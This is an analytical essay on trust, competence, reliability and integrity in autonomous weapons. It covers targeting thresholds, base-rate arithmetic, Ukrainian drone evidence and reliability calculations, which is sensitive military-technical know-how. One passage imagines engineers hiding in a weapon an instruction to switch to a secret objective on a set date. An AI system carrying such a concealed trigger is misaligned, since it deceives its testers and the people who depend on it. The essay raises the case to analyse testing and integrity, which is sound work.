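# Competence, reliability and integrity in the design of autonomous weapons

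## What the three attributes mean and how they relate to trust

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). Israel's Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radars, dates from the early 1990s. Newer designs use AI to recognise targets and can keep working after an enemy jams their radio link. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon may be unable to correct it afterwards, and so depends on work that other people did months or years before.

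Competence is the ability to do a stated task, including holding fire when an attack would be wrong. Reliability is the probability of doing that task without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Integrity means honesty, acceptable motives and acceptance of responsibility in the people who design, build, test and buy the weapon, and it also means that nobody has altered the weapon itself without authority. Writers on the subject disagree about how these attributes fit together, whether a machine can have all of them, and which weapons count as autonomous.

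### Autonomous weapons and their neighbours

The United States Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. The directive's definitions have spread into public debate, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The department recognises three levels of autonomy. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon does the same while a person watches and can step in. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive used this wording when the White House told the Pentagon in mid-2026 to review and update it within 90 days.

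Governments have been looking for a common definition in the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 4 September 2026 the group agreed on a characterization that covers any combination of weapons and technological components that can together identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. An earlier draft, the *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025), specified that a system still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. On that reading, telling a drone to look for radars does not amount to choosing the radar it hits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the characterization in a July draft workable and warned against narrowing it.

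Aurel Sari is less satisfied with the wording the group adopted. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari points out that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that merely helps. A weather station may feed data to a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without it. The adopted text requires only that the components operate together. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the nodes that spot and confirm a target may change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. Sari's concern is legal, but this is also an engineering problem, because testers cannot establish the competence or reliability of a combination they cannot specify beforehand.

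The wording may yet change. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the 128 states party to the convention agreed in November 2026 to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years, after some objected to the word "negotiate". They did not commit to binding rules.

A person operates a remotely operated weapon over a data link, finding the target, choosing it and firing. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person but does not itself attack. Many fielded systems fit none of these descriptions neatly because people and machines share the work of finding, choosing and attacking targets, which is called hybrid operation.

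Just Security gives several examples. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. Operators flew earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 by hand until the final dive. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed it as supervised by an operator, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said the operator makes the final decision on every attack. The Altius could therefore fall under any of the Pentagon's three levels, depending on what its users allow it to do.

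The Harpy and, reportedly, the V2U are at the autonomous end of the spectrum. Russia deployed the V2U munition in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence described it as needing no operator to select and engage targets. Outsiders cannot always tell how autonomous a weapon is. Some analysts concluded that the Turkish Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously in Libya's civil war, but its manufacturer disputes this.

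The division of labour between people and machine can blur during a single mission, even if it was clear at the start. Suppose a person selects a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack it. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives and the drones hunt for individual tanks in the area, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking what the person selected. The Pentagon's definition of a target group does not settle this. In such cases, the three attributes have to describe the people and the machine together, because neither does the whole task.

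### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on someone or something when being wrong would be costly. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify that dependence, whether or not anyone trusts the person or thing. A sailor may trust a ship's compass for years without knowing that nearby iron nails are pulling the needle off true, in which case the compass is trusted but not trustworthy. A crew that refuses to steer by a new compass in good working order is failing to trust a trustworthy instrument.

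Soldiers' use of an autonomous weapon is poor evidence that they trust it or that it is trustworthy. People accept the privacy policies of online services they do not trust because the services are too convenient to give up, and a soldier ordered to operate a weapon has even less choice. Even if soldiers do trust a weapon, their trust does not show that the weapon deserves it.

Official documents often fail to separate these ideas. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, criticises the European Commission's expert group on AI for borrowing, with no further analysis, a definition in which trust may be a set of beliefs, a willingness to depend, or both. Engineers tend to separate the ideas and leave the psychology to others. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, treat trustworthiness as the result of measuring a system objectively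 against appropriate standards. They acknowledge the separate question of how users come to trust the system, or stop trusting it, but set it aside.

Objective measurement still requires stating who depends on the system and for what. Philosophers often treat trust as a three-place relation between the person who trusts, the one trusted, and what the trusted one is supposed to do. The acceptable failure rate also depends on how much harm a failure would do. A robot that drops one pepper in ten may be good enough for a farm, but the same gripping software would be unacceptable in a rescue robot that dropped one child in ten.

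An older objection to the whole vocabulary, held by many philosophers, is that we can trust only conscious agents and merely rely on everything else. We rely on a shelf to hold books, but a shelf has no attitude to what it does and cannot apologise if it collapses. Defining trust as a willingness to depend on "someone or something" avoids this dispute for competence and reliability, which a machine can plainly have, but not for integrity.

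### Devitt's two-component model

In 2018 the philosopher Kate Devitt took a model of trust from the management literature and applied it to autonomous systems. The model makes trust, T, a function of competence, C, and integrity, I:

T = f(C, I)

Competence consists of skills, reliability and experience. Integrity consists of motives, honesty and character. Character here means a disposition to take responsibility and consider others, regardless of one's ability. A weapon's skills would include telling a tank from a bus in an infrared image. Its experience would presumably be the data, trials and missions behind the current version.

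Devitt does not specify weights or a scale for f, which leaves open whether great competence can make up for poor integrity. Suppose, for illustration, that both are scored from 0 to 1, and that a weapon scores 0.9 for competence while its maker scores 0.1 for integrity. Trust is 0.5 if f averages the two scores but 0.09 if f multiplies them, and in the second case even perfect competence would raise it only to 0.1.

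Devitt proposes that, with integrity held constant, trust rises as competence approaches the human level, peaks there, and then declines as the machine's performance goes beyond what people can follow. Devitt's example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was very strong, but Lee could not see the reason for it and left the table. Devitt asks what soldiers should do if an AI commander gave an equally baffling order. The hypothesis is untested, as Devitt says, but it shows that T stands for trust and cannot stand for trustworthiness, since people trust a machine less past the peak even though it is more competent.

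An anonymous reviewer of Devitt's work objected to treating reliability as part of competence, arguing that skills and experience produce competence, whereas reliability is a sign of it. Devitt conceded that reliability is not an input to competence but kept it in the model because it is a property of a trustworthy system and can vary independently of skills and experience. For example, a skilled, experienced carpenter may become unreliable after a divorce leads to heavy drinking. Reliability also includes things that skills and experience do not provide, such as redundancy, which means duplicating parts so that the system keeps working if one fails.

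The reply seems right about independence, and machines illustrate it better than carpenters do. A missile whose software classifies targets very well can have a battery that fails in the cold. But if competence contains both its causes and one of its results, an assessor who adds up the three parts may count the same evidence twice. Treating reliability as separate from competence avoids this.

Integrity raises a different difficulty, because a missile has no motives and cannot be honest or dishonest. Devitt suggests that integrity may belong instead to the engineers, designers and company representatives. On this view, if they report honestly to regulators and other experts what the system can do, the system need not convey integrity to its users. Chance and colleagues likewise want assessors to consider the principles that govern the people and companies behind the technology. Heather Roff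 and David Danks go further, arguing that full trust in a weapon requires some grasp of the values behind its behaviour.

### Why one failure can be enough

Devitt draws on management research suggesting that a single breach of integrity may end trust in a way that a single lapse of competence does not. This is partly because people treat competence as specific to a domain, so that a bad driver may still be a good accountant, but take dishonesty in one matter as a warning about all others. Trust in someone's integrity also reassures people that the person will not exploit them when the chance comes, while confidence in someone's ability does not.

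This research concerns people and firms, and it may not apply unchanged to the purchase of weapons. But weapons buyers learn about competence and reliability largely from the maker's own tests, which is another reason to expect the same pattern. A sensor's poor test results in fog are evidence about that sensor in fog, whereas one falsified test report removes the buyer's grounds for believing the maker's other reports.

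A single error of competence can make people lose trust in a machine, whereas between people only dishonesty tends to have that effect. Devitt's examples are an image-recognition program that labelled a pattern of wavy lines a starfish, and the first death in a Tesla on autopilot, when the car failed to distinguish light reflected from a truck from the light of the sky. Human drivers often make fatal errors of perception, yet this one crash put the whole technology in doubt. This is probably because people base their trust in a machine on its record. They do not know how it works, so when it makes a mistake that no person would make, they cannot tell how many more such mistakes to expect. When a human driver misjudges a bend, they can assume that the driver still has other basic abilities, such as recognising a truck.

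These examples illustrate the claim but do not establish it, because neither includes a measurement of anyone's trust before and after the error. There is also evidence of excessive trust. Tesla drivers have taken their hands off the wheel against instructions. Operators of automated oil drilling have sometimes failed to supervise the system as required, and at other times have ignored it and made worse decisions themselves. A complete account of trust in weapons has to allow for both automation bias, which is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more likely to be right than the alternative.

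### Four facets of trust

The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman divide trust more finely. They studied how ordinary people use and understand words about trust and found that the words cluster around four ideas: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up performance trust, and the other two make up moral trust. People usually consider performance when judging a machine, and both performance and morality when judging each other. Wood, who applies this scheme to weapons, thinks there are good reasons to consider the moral facets of some machines too.

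Three of the facets match the attributes easily. "Capable" corresponds to competence, "reliable" to reliability, and "sincere" to the integrity of the makers. "Ethical" has to be split between competence and integrity. Designers can specify that a weapon holds fire near civilians, and testers can measure whether it does, so this behaviour falls under competence. Whether the designers cared enough to specify it is a matter of their integrity.

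| Attribute | Place in Devitt's model | Malle and Ullman's facets | Who or what has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Skills and experience | Capable; ethical, as restraint in attack | The weapon, together with its operators in hybrid operation |
| Reliability | A part of competence | Reliable | The weapon, together with its operators in hybrid operation |
| Integrity of the makers | Motives, honesty and character | Sincere; ethical, as concern for those at risk | The people who design, build, test and buy |
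| Technical integrity | None | None | The weapon in service, with its software and data |

Reliability has its own row because engineers specify and test it differently from competence. To judge competence, testers can set targets and decoys in front of a weapon and score what it does. To judge reliability, they must specify how long the performance must last and under what conditions, then repeat the trial often enough to estimate a probability. Chance and colleagues also separate the two in their eight categories of trustworthiness, one of which covers whether a system can execute its tasks and another how consistently it does so "under specified conditions for a specified period of time".

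### Two imaginary weapons

Wood compares a weapon that strikes more capably and reliably with one that strikes less often because its designers built in safeguards for civilians. In a hypothetical example, a buyer tries to rank two such weapons, each of which meets 100 enemy vehicles. An attack would be right in 80 of these encounters and wrong in the other 20 because so many civilians are nearby.

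| | Attacks when right (of 80) | Holds fire when wrong (of 20) | Correct (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon A | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Weapon B | 60 | 19 | 79 |

Weapon A has the higher total score, but the total depends on where the test took place. Let p be the share of encounters in which an attack would be wrong. Weapon A is correct in 0.95(1 − p) + 0.40p of all encounters, and weapon B in 0.75(1 − p) + 0.95p. The two are equal when p is about 0.27. Weapon A scores higher when p is below that value, as in a desert battle with few civilians, and weapon B scores higher when p is above it, as in a city.

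The total also gives every error the same weight. Suppose weapon A makes 4 errors of omission and 12 wrongful attacks, while weapon B makes 20 errors of omission and 1 wrongful attack. If a wrongful attack counts as much as w errors of omission, A's weighted total is 4 + 12w and B's is 20 + w, so B is better if w exceeds about 1.5. Few people would set w that low, and the law does not leave the choice entirely to the buyer, because the principle of proportionality will often forbid a strike that a weapon is able to carry out.

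A single figure can also hide why a weapon holds fire. Weapon B holds fire in 39 of 100 encounters, but so would a defective weapon whose release mechanism jammed at random 39% of the time. Only a breakdown by whether civilians are nearby distinguishes the two. B holds fire in 95% of the cases near civilians and 25% of the others, whereas the defective weapon would hold fire equally often in both.

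Calling A "more reliable" is therefore incomplete without stating the task. A is more reliable at hitting enemy vehicles, but if the task is to hit them except where civilians are too close, A fails to hold fire in those cases more often than not. Wood similarly argues that trust depends on the mission, since peacekeepers may find a purely offensive drone deeply untrustworthy, while a regular unit fighting an army of similar strength may trust it highly.

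Wood concludes that the question of which weapon is more trustworthy is flawed. This goes slightly too far, because a buyer has to choose, and the numbers above are enough to rank the two weapons once the mission and the seriousness of each error are fixed. But no single score holds for every mission, and even a ranking for one mission would leave out the makers' honesty, since it assumes the numbers are true.

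### Integrity as an engineering term

Computer scientists use "integrity" to mean the "absence of improper system alterations", a sense unrelated to character. The definition comes from a classification by Avizienis and colleagues, which Chance and colleagues cite. For a weapon, technical integrity is the assurance that the weapon in service, including its software and data, is the one that was tested and that nobody has altered it without authority.

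The integrity of a weapon's makers and its technical integrity can fail separately. Devitt imagines programmers who build a robot that passes every test and behaves well for years, but who hide in it an instruction to switch to a secret objective on a certain date. The robot has full technical integrity because nobody has tampered with it since its tests, even though its makers have no integrity. By contrast, an honest manufacturer's missile would lose its technical integrity if an enemy agent at a depot changed its list of permitted targets. Comparing the software in service with the tested copy would expose the agent's change but not the hidden instruction, which was already in the tested copy.

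Machines that keep learning in service are harder to classify. If the military has authorised the learning, the resulting changes are not improper, but after enough of them the weapon is no longer the one that testers examined. Chance and colleagues note that most existing standards assume fixed requirements and a system that testers finish checking before deployment. They recommend that systems whose functions change in use be monitored throughout operation to detect any drift into an untrustworthy state.

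## Competence: building a weapon that can tell when to attack and when not to

Testers can check a weapon only against a stated task, so work on competence begins with a description of what the weapon must do. Designers then choose sensors, gather data, build the software that recognises targets, set the confidence level required for an attack, and define what the weapon does below that level. An error in the description is the hardest to catch, because a weapon that meets a poor description passes every test based on it.

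### The task and the conditions of use

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) defines a system's mission as a set of goals to achieve in a given environment. Transient goals lapse once the system reaches them, while invariant goals are constraints it must always respect. For a driverless car, reaching the destination is a transient goal and avoiding collisions is an invariant one. For a weapon, hitting an armoured vehicle is transient, while staying inside a set area and holding fire near civilians are invariant. Designers have to state both kinds of goal, because a weapon can satisfy every constraint by never firing, and without constraints it may hit civilians as well as its targets.

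They also have to state the operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, targets, enemy actions and users they intend the weapon for. These conditions are as much a design choice as the software. Recognising any enemy vehicle in any weather is far harder than recognising tracked armoured vehicles by daylight in a strip of the front that civilians have left, so a team whose software fails at the wider task may still succeed at the narrower one.

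The weapon can enforce some of these limits itself, with a map boundary, a timer or a light meter, but it cannot determine whether the civilians have left. Before launch, somebody has to confirm that they have, and that may stop being true during the flight.

### Sensors and data

Small attack drones carry cheap sensors because each drone flies once. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a guidance module, with a camera and a small computer, that costs about $50 to $100. This figure comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Many drones still send analogue video, which has poor resolution but is cheap and dependable.

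Camera resolution limits the distance at which software can recognise an object. Suppose a camera has a 90-degree field of view and 1,280 pixels across the frame. At 500 metres the frame takes in about 1,000 metres of ground, so a vehicle 6 metres long covers about 8 pixels. At 1 kilometre it covers about 4. With a lens that has half the field of view, the vehicle covers about 19 pixels at 500 metres, but the frame takes in only about 400 metres of ground and may miss the vehicle.

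Lock-on range matters more when the enemy is jamming. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within roughly 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. If a drone can lock on to its target from outside that radius, it can finish the attack after losing its link to the pilot. Fog, rain, snow and darkness shorten the range of ordinary and infrared cameras. Radar and acoustic sensors can help, but they have limits too.

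Developers want training footage from the conditions the weapon will meet. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence has 500,000 hours of combat drone video from Ukraine for training targeting models. The footage is already labelled and covers varied weather and terrain, according to *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site.

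Even a collection this large can mislead. Commanders send drones where they expect to find the enemy, so military vehicles probably make up a larger share of the footage than of the traffic on an ordinary road. A person labelling the video can usually identify a truck but may be unable to tell who is inside it. Footage also goes out of date as armies change their camouflage and decoys. Ukrainian developers deal with this by training small models on small datasets. They can update these models quickly and run them on inexpensive chips, but the small datasets probably contain fewer examples of unusual things, such as farm machinery, ambulances and burnt-out wrecks.

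### From detection to tracking

Recognition software detects an object, classifies it as a tank, a car or a person, and tracks it as it moves. Designers can program some recognition by hand. A weapon that homes in on radar signals, for instance, can compare each signal with a list of known ones. Images of a tank vary too much with angle, light, mud and netting for a list to work, so developers train a neural network on examples.

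Such networks are often brittle, meaning they fail on cases only slightly different from those they were trained on. Cools and Maathuis (2024) found this repeatedly in *Trust or Bust*, their review of 45 studies from 2013 to 2023.

A weapon can lose track of a target even after recognising it correctly. Combat footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Stepanenko (2025) describes the case in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. If people had been standing by the debris, the strike could have hurt them even though the drone's target was correctly chosen.

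### The threshold for attack

A classifier typically gives each object a score between 0 and 1, and designers choose the score above which the weapon treats an object as a target. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the weapon flags. Specificity is the share of other objects that it leaves alone. Weapon A in the earlier comparison had 95% sensitivity and 40% specificity, and weapon B had 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

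The share of flagged objects that are real targets matters more to people near the weapon. Suppose a weapon with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity watches a road on which 1,000 vehicles pass, 20 of them military. It flags 19 of the military vehicles and 49 (5%) of the 980 civilian ones, so only 19 of its 68 flags, or 28%, are right. On a road where 500 of the 1,000 vehicles are military, the same weapon flags 475 military vehicles and 25 civilian ones, so 95% of its flags are right.

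If s is sensitivity, c is specificity and b is the share of military vehicles in the traffic, then:

share of flags that are right = sb / [sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)]

The weapon is identical on both roads, so a claim of "95% accuracy" means little unless the maker says where it applies. For 95% of its flags on the first road to be correct, the weapon could raise only one false flag for every 19 correct ones. That requires a specificity of about 99.9%, which testers could confirm only by showing the weapon thousands of civilian vehicles.

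The same arithmetic affects the score itself. Suppose half the vehicles in the training footage were military, and 95% of the images that scored 0.95 showed military vehicles, which is odds of 19 to 1. Those odds hold only if military and civilian vehicles are equally common, and the road with 20 military vehicles has 49 civilian vehicles for each military one. There, the odds for the same image fall to 19 to 49, which is again a 28% chance that the vehicle is military. Engineers can correct the score if they know the mix of traffic, but in a war they may have only a rough idea of it.

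Raising the threshold reduces false flags but increases missed targets. Suppose a stricter setting lowers sensitivity to 70% and raises specificity to 99.5%. On the road with 20 military vehicles, the weapon now flags 14 of them and about 5 civilian vehicles. About 74% of its flags are correct, and it misses 6 targets.

The right threshold for attacking depends on w, the number of missed targets that count as much as one wrongful attack, as in the comparison of weapons A and B. If p is the probability that the object is a real target, the expected loss is (1 − p)w from attacking and p from holding fire. Attacking is better only when p exceeds w/(1 + w), which is 0.95 for w = 19 and 0.99 for w = 99. Choosing a threshold therefore means choosing a value for w, even if nobody on the design team writes it down.

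### What happens when the weapon is unsure

With a single threshold, the software has to classify every object as a target or a non-target. Designers can add a lower threshold, so that the weapon abstains when an object's score falls between the two. It might then hold fire and keep searching, return to base, or ask a person.

A drone that holds fire is still in the air with a live warhead and a draining battery, so its designers have to specify where it comes down and whether the warhead disarms. If it has to return, it can't fly as far out. Stepanenko describes a Ukrainian "mothership" that can deliver two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres away but can come back only from missions of up to 100 kilometres. Asking a person what to do requires a working radio link. Jamming breaks that link, and is one of the main reasons for putting guidance on board.

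VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, has a cruise mode that the pilot can switch on when jamming disrupts the link. The drone then holds its height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jammed area, where the pilot can take over again. This is useful because the drone neither crashes nor attacks in the meantime. Once the pilot has locked the drone on to a target, however, it completes the attack without further input, and a pilot who has lost the link cannot call it off. Any check for doubtful cases therefore has to come before lock-on or run on the drone itself.

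A weapon can also be confident when it should be unsure. If developers train a classifier only on tanks, trucks and cars, it may label a combine harvester a tank with a high score because it has no better label to choose. A separate check on whether an object resembles anything in the training data can catch some of these cases. But an enemy could exploit that check by using odd paint or netting to keep the weapon permanently unsure about a tank. Commanders who then see their drones return unused may ask for a lower threshold for attack, which would bring back the false identifications.

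### Evidence from Ukraine

Much of the published evidence on target recognition in combat comes from Ukraine. In June 2025, neither side was using AI drones at scale, according to Stepanenko. Ukraine has since rapidly developed and scaled up semi-autonomous, AI-enabled strike drones, according to *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (Wong, 2026). *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) finds that drone autonomy is improving but still needs significant involvement by pilots. Usually, a pilot flies the drone, finds the target and locks on, and software then steers the final approach (terminal guidance).

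The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes the clearest published trial, which took place in September 2026. Brave1 is the Ukrainian government's organisation for developing defence technology. Seven manufacturers each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle and needed at least two hits to pass. Six passed, and the organisers recommended their products for purchase.

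| Source | Sample | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | Interviews, with no count of missions | Combat; drones with and without autonomous navigation | About 70–80% of attacks succeed with it, 10–20% without |
| CSIS, March 2025 | Interviews, with no count of targets | Recognition by software on the drone | Range of 1 km on average in combat and up to 2 km at best, up from 300 m |
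| Stepanenko, June 2025 | One manufacturer, after almost two years of tests | Small drones with a live video feed, near the front | Cameras cannot recognise targets at 500 m; poor homing on moving targets |
| Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, September 2026 | Seven manufacturers, up to three flights each | Trial; 2 km flight, moving target acquired from at least 500 m | Six manufacturers hit at least twice |

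The success rates in the first row would be a very large improvement, but they are estimates from people who use or sell the equipment. CSIS summarises the gain as three to four times, although its ranges imply anything from 3.5 to 8 times. The software would add much less for highly skilled pilots, who already succeed 30 to 50% of the time, compared with 10 to 15% for most missions with small, cheap drones. A mission counts as a success if the drone hits the tank or trench anywhere, even if the hit doesn't destroy it.

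According to Stepanenko's manufacturer, terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but crews struggled to bring quadcopters close enough to a target to use it. If the 70 to 80% counts only drones that got close enough to lock on, the success rate for whole missions is lower.

The 2026 trial is better evidence because every manufacturer faced the same task and the same pass mark. Six of them locked on at a distance that a manufacturer had called out of reach 16 months earlier, which suggests real progress. However, the drones were fairly large, with propellers of more than 10 inches. Three attempts are also few, and a drone that hits half the time would pass such a test half the time. The ministry mentions no decoys or civilian vehicles on the course, so the trial tested whether the drones could hit a target, not whether they would avoid attacking anything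 else. The ministry also reports that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold during 2026, but it doesn't give the number of strikes or failures.

For several systems, the only evidence of performance is the makers' claims. The company behind ZIR, a recognition kit for drones, says it locks on from 1 kilometre, strikes to within about 90 centimetres and can follow targets moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour. Manufacturers say VGI-9 can hit targets moving at 80 kilometres an hour. ZIR's list of recognisable objects includes civilian cars and minivans, which is encouraging, but CSIS gives no figure for how often the software misidentifies one as a military vehicle.

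The evidence on drones that choose their own targets is thinner still. The developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy described an experiment near Bakhmut, about two years earlier, in which drones lost contact with their operators after entering a set area, then searched for, chose and attacked targets. Sizov, relaying an article in *New Scientist*, reports that the developers later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers in the area. There is no count of wrong or failed attacks. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, cites the Ukrainian specialist Serhii Beskrestnov as saying that new versions of Russia's Geran Seeker and Molniya drones recognise targets on board, but it gives no hit rates.

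None of these accounts gives a specificity, so readers can't calculate from them what share of flags would be correct on a given road. The evidence on decoys is mixed. CSIS credits AI with spotting decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but the same study lists inflatable tanks and false artillery among the things that confuse both recognition software and people.

### Recognising a target and judging an attack lawful

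Even a weapon that identified soldiers perfectly would still need to tell which of them it must not attack. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on soldiers who have clearly shown that they are surrendering or who are too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape. A classifier that identifies soldiers would give a soldier the same label before and after he drops his rifle. Developers could train software to detect raised hands, but people also surrender by waving a cloth, climbing out of a vehicle or lying still, and an attacker may fake any of these signs.

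Vehicles raise a similar problem, because their legal status can depend on their use. A civilian van is a lawful target if it is carrying ammunition to the front, but not if it is carrying villagers away. An armoured ambulance has legal protection even if it has the same hull as a troop carrier.

Proportionality is even harder to assess. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A camera may help to count the people near a truck, but its image doesn't show the advantage of destroying the truck, which depends on the commander's plan, what the truck carries, and whether the enemy has others. Cools and Maathuis conclude that no practical method exists for reproducing these judgments in software, and that attempts to translate the law and military rules of engagement into code have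 mostly failed.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it may sound. More than half the studies in the review are position papers, which argue a case without testing a system, and the search stopped at the end of 2023. Newer models may reason much better about a written description of an attack, but a drone with an inexpensive chip would still lack most of the facts in such a description.

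### Can a narrow task avoid these judgments?

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that a well-designed weapon does not need to make such judgments, because people can make them in advance. A commander picks a place, a period and a class of target for which any attack would be lawful, and the weapon only has to recognise targets of that class. The Fourth Law has plans for sentry drones that would wait in front of a trench, detect incoming attack drones and ram them. An attack drone has no crew to surrender or lie wounded, and few civilians are likely to be near it over a battlefield. Much the same is true of a ship's gun that shoots down missiles far out at sea.

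In such places nearly everything the weapon flags will be a real target, so even moderate specificity can be enough. The commander can allow for the worst case by assuming the largest number of civilians who might be in the area and limiting the size of the warhead. A tired pilot under fire, steering a drone by hand through a jammed video link, has no obvious advantage over software at this kind of task. On this view, the software should be judged against that pilot rather than against a lawyer who has time to think.

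Critics can answer that a narrow task does not stay narrow in war. An armoured column is a narrow class of target until a crew climbs out with raised hands or refugees join the same road. Even the sentry drone has to distinguish enemy drones from friendly ones. An enemy who learns that a weapon works only in open country will move into towns, and the weapon's owners will then want to use it there. Each extension may look small, but the commander's original judgment did not cover it.

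The base-rate arithmetic raises a further objection, even if nobody moves the boundary. If the weapon destroys everything it flags on the road with 500 military and 500 civilian vehicles, 25 military and 475 civilian vehicles remain. If it searches again with the same sensitivity and specificity, it will flag about 24 of each, and half its attacks will be wrong. The real figure could be worse, since the tanks it missed the first time may be the best hidden. Its makers could promise that 95% of its flags would be right only for the original mix of vehicles, which the weapon's own attacks have changed.

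The case for narrow tasks is therefore strong where civilians and crews are almost always absent, as with missiles over open sea, and much weaker on a road. It also depends on the design limiting how long the weapon may search, and how many attacks it may make, before somebody looks at the place again, because a commander's judgement that a place contains mostly lawful targets may go out of date.

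## Reliability: how it is calculated and tested

Engineers estimate a weapon's reliability by calculating it from the reliability of its parts or by testing whole weapons and counting failures. They developed both methods for hardware such as radios and engines. Autonomous weapons also depend on software, much of it trained on examples, and face an enemy who looks for their weak points.

### From parts to whole weapons

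Suppose a part has the same small chance λ of failing in every hour of use. It survives a very short interval dt with probability 1 − λdt, and multiplying these probabilities over a time t gives:

R(t) = exp(−λt)

A drone that fails on average once every 200 flight hours has λ = 0.005 per hour. It completes a 2-hour flight with probability exp(−0.01), or 99%, and a 20-hour patrol with probability exp(−0.1), or 90%. Its chance of flying 200 hours without a failure is only 37%, so most of these drones fail before reaching their "mean time between failures" of 200 hours.

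The formula assumes that λ stays constant as the part ages. This is roughly true of electronics in the middle of their service life, but new equipment fails more often because of assembly faults, and old equipment because it wears out. A single-use attack drone may fly for only 20 minutes, all of them in the early period when assembly faults appear. A missile may spend ten years in storage and a few minutes in the air. Engineers usually estimate the probability of success per launch for such weapons instead.

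When a weapon needs every part to work, and the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₖ

The same rule applies to the steps of an attack. Suppose a drone has a 98% chance of launching properly, 90% of getting through jamming, 90% of finding its target, 95% of staying locked on and 97% of detonating. Its chance of completing the attack is only 73%. Improving the weakest steps raises that figure the most. A warhead that always detonated would bring it to 75%, whereas a drone that always found its target would bring it to 81%.

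### Redundancy and shared causes of failure

A designer can add spare units. If one working unit out of n is enough, and each works with probability r, the group has a reliability of:

R = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Two navigation units that each work 90% of the time give 99%, and three give 99.9%.

For a part that makes decisions, the gain from using several units depends on how the designer combines them. Suppose two recognition programs each miss 10% of real targets and wrongly flag 5% of other objects, and that their errors are independent. If the weapon attacks when either program flags a target, it misses 1% of targets but wrongly flags almost 10% of other objects. If it attacks only when both agree, it wrongly flags 0.25% of other objects but misses 19% of targets. With three such programs and a majority vote, both error rates are lower than a single program's, at 2.8% for missed targets and 0.7%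 for wrong flags.

All these gains depend on the units failing independently. Suppose each navigation unit fails 10% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that disables every unit at once, such as a jammed satellite signal. Two units then fail together with probability 0.01 + 0.09², or about 1.8%, instead of 1%. Adding more units cannot bring the probability that they all fail below 1%.

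Identical software is the extreme case of correlated failure, because an input that defeats one copy defeats them all. Suppose a commander sends ten drones at one target and each has a 30% chance of missing. If the misses are independent, all ten miss about six times in a million. If the target's camouflage also has a 2% chance of fooling the recognition software they share, all ten miss at least 2% of the time, more than 3,000 times as often.

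In May 2025, many drone boats failed together when the US Navy tried to launch 30 of them running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, and crews were still towing them to shore at 9 a.m. the next day, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats idled. If each boat had an independent 5% chance of stopping, a dozen or more out of 30 would stop together less than once in 100 million launches, so a shared cause is far more likely. In a follow-up report, four sailors pointed to the software configuration and warned of possible loss of life unless it was corrected at once. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

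Idling may be sensible when a single boat in open water can't interpret its situation, but a dozen boats idling at once can endanger other vessels nearby.

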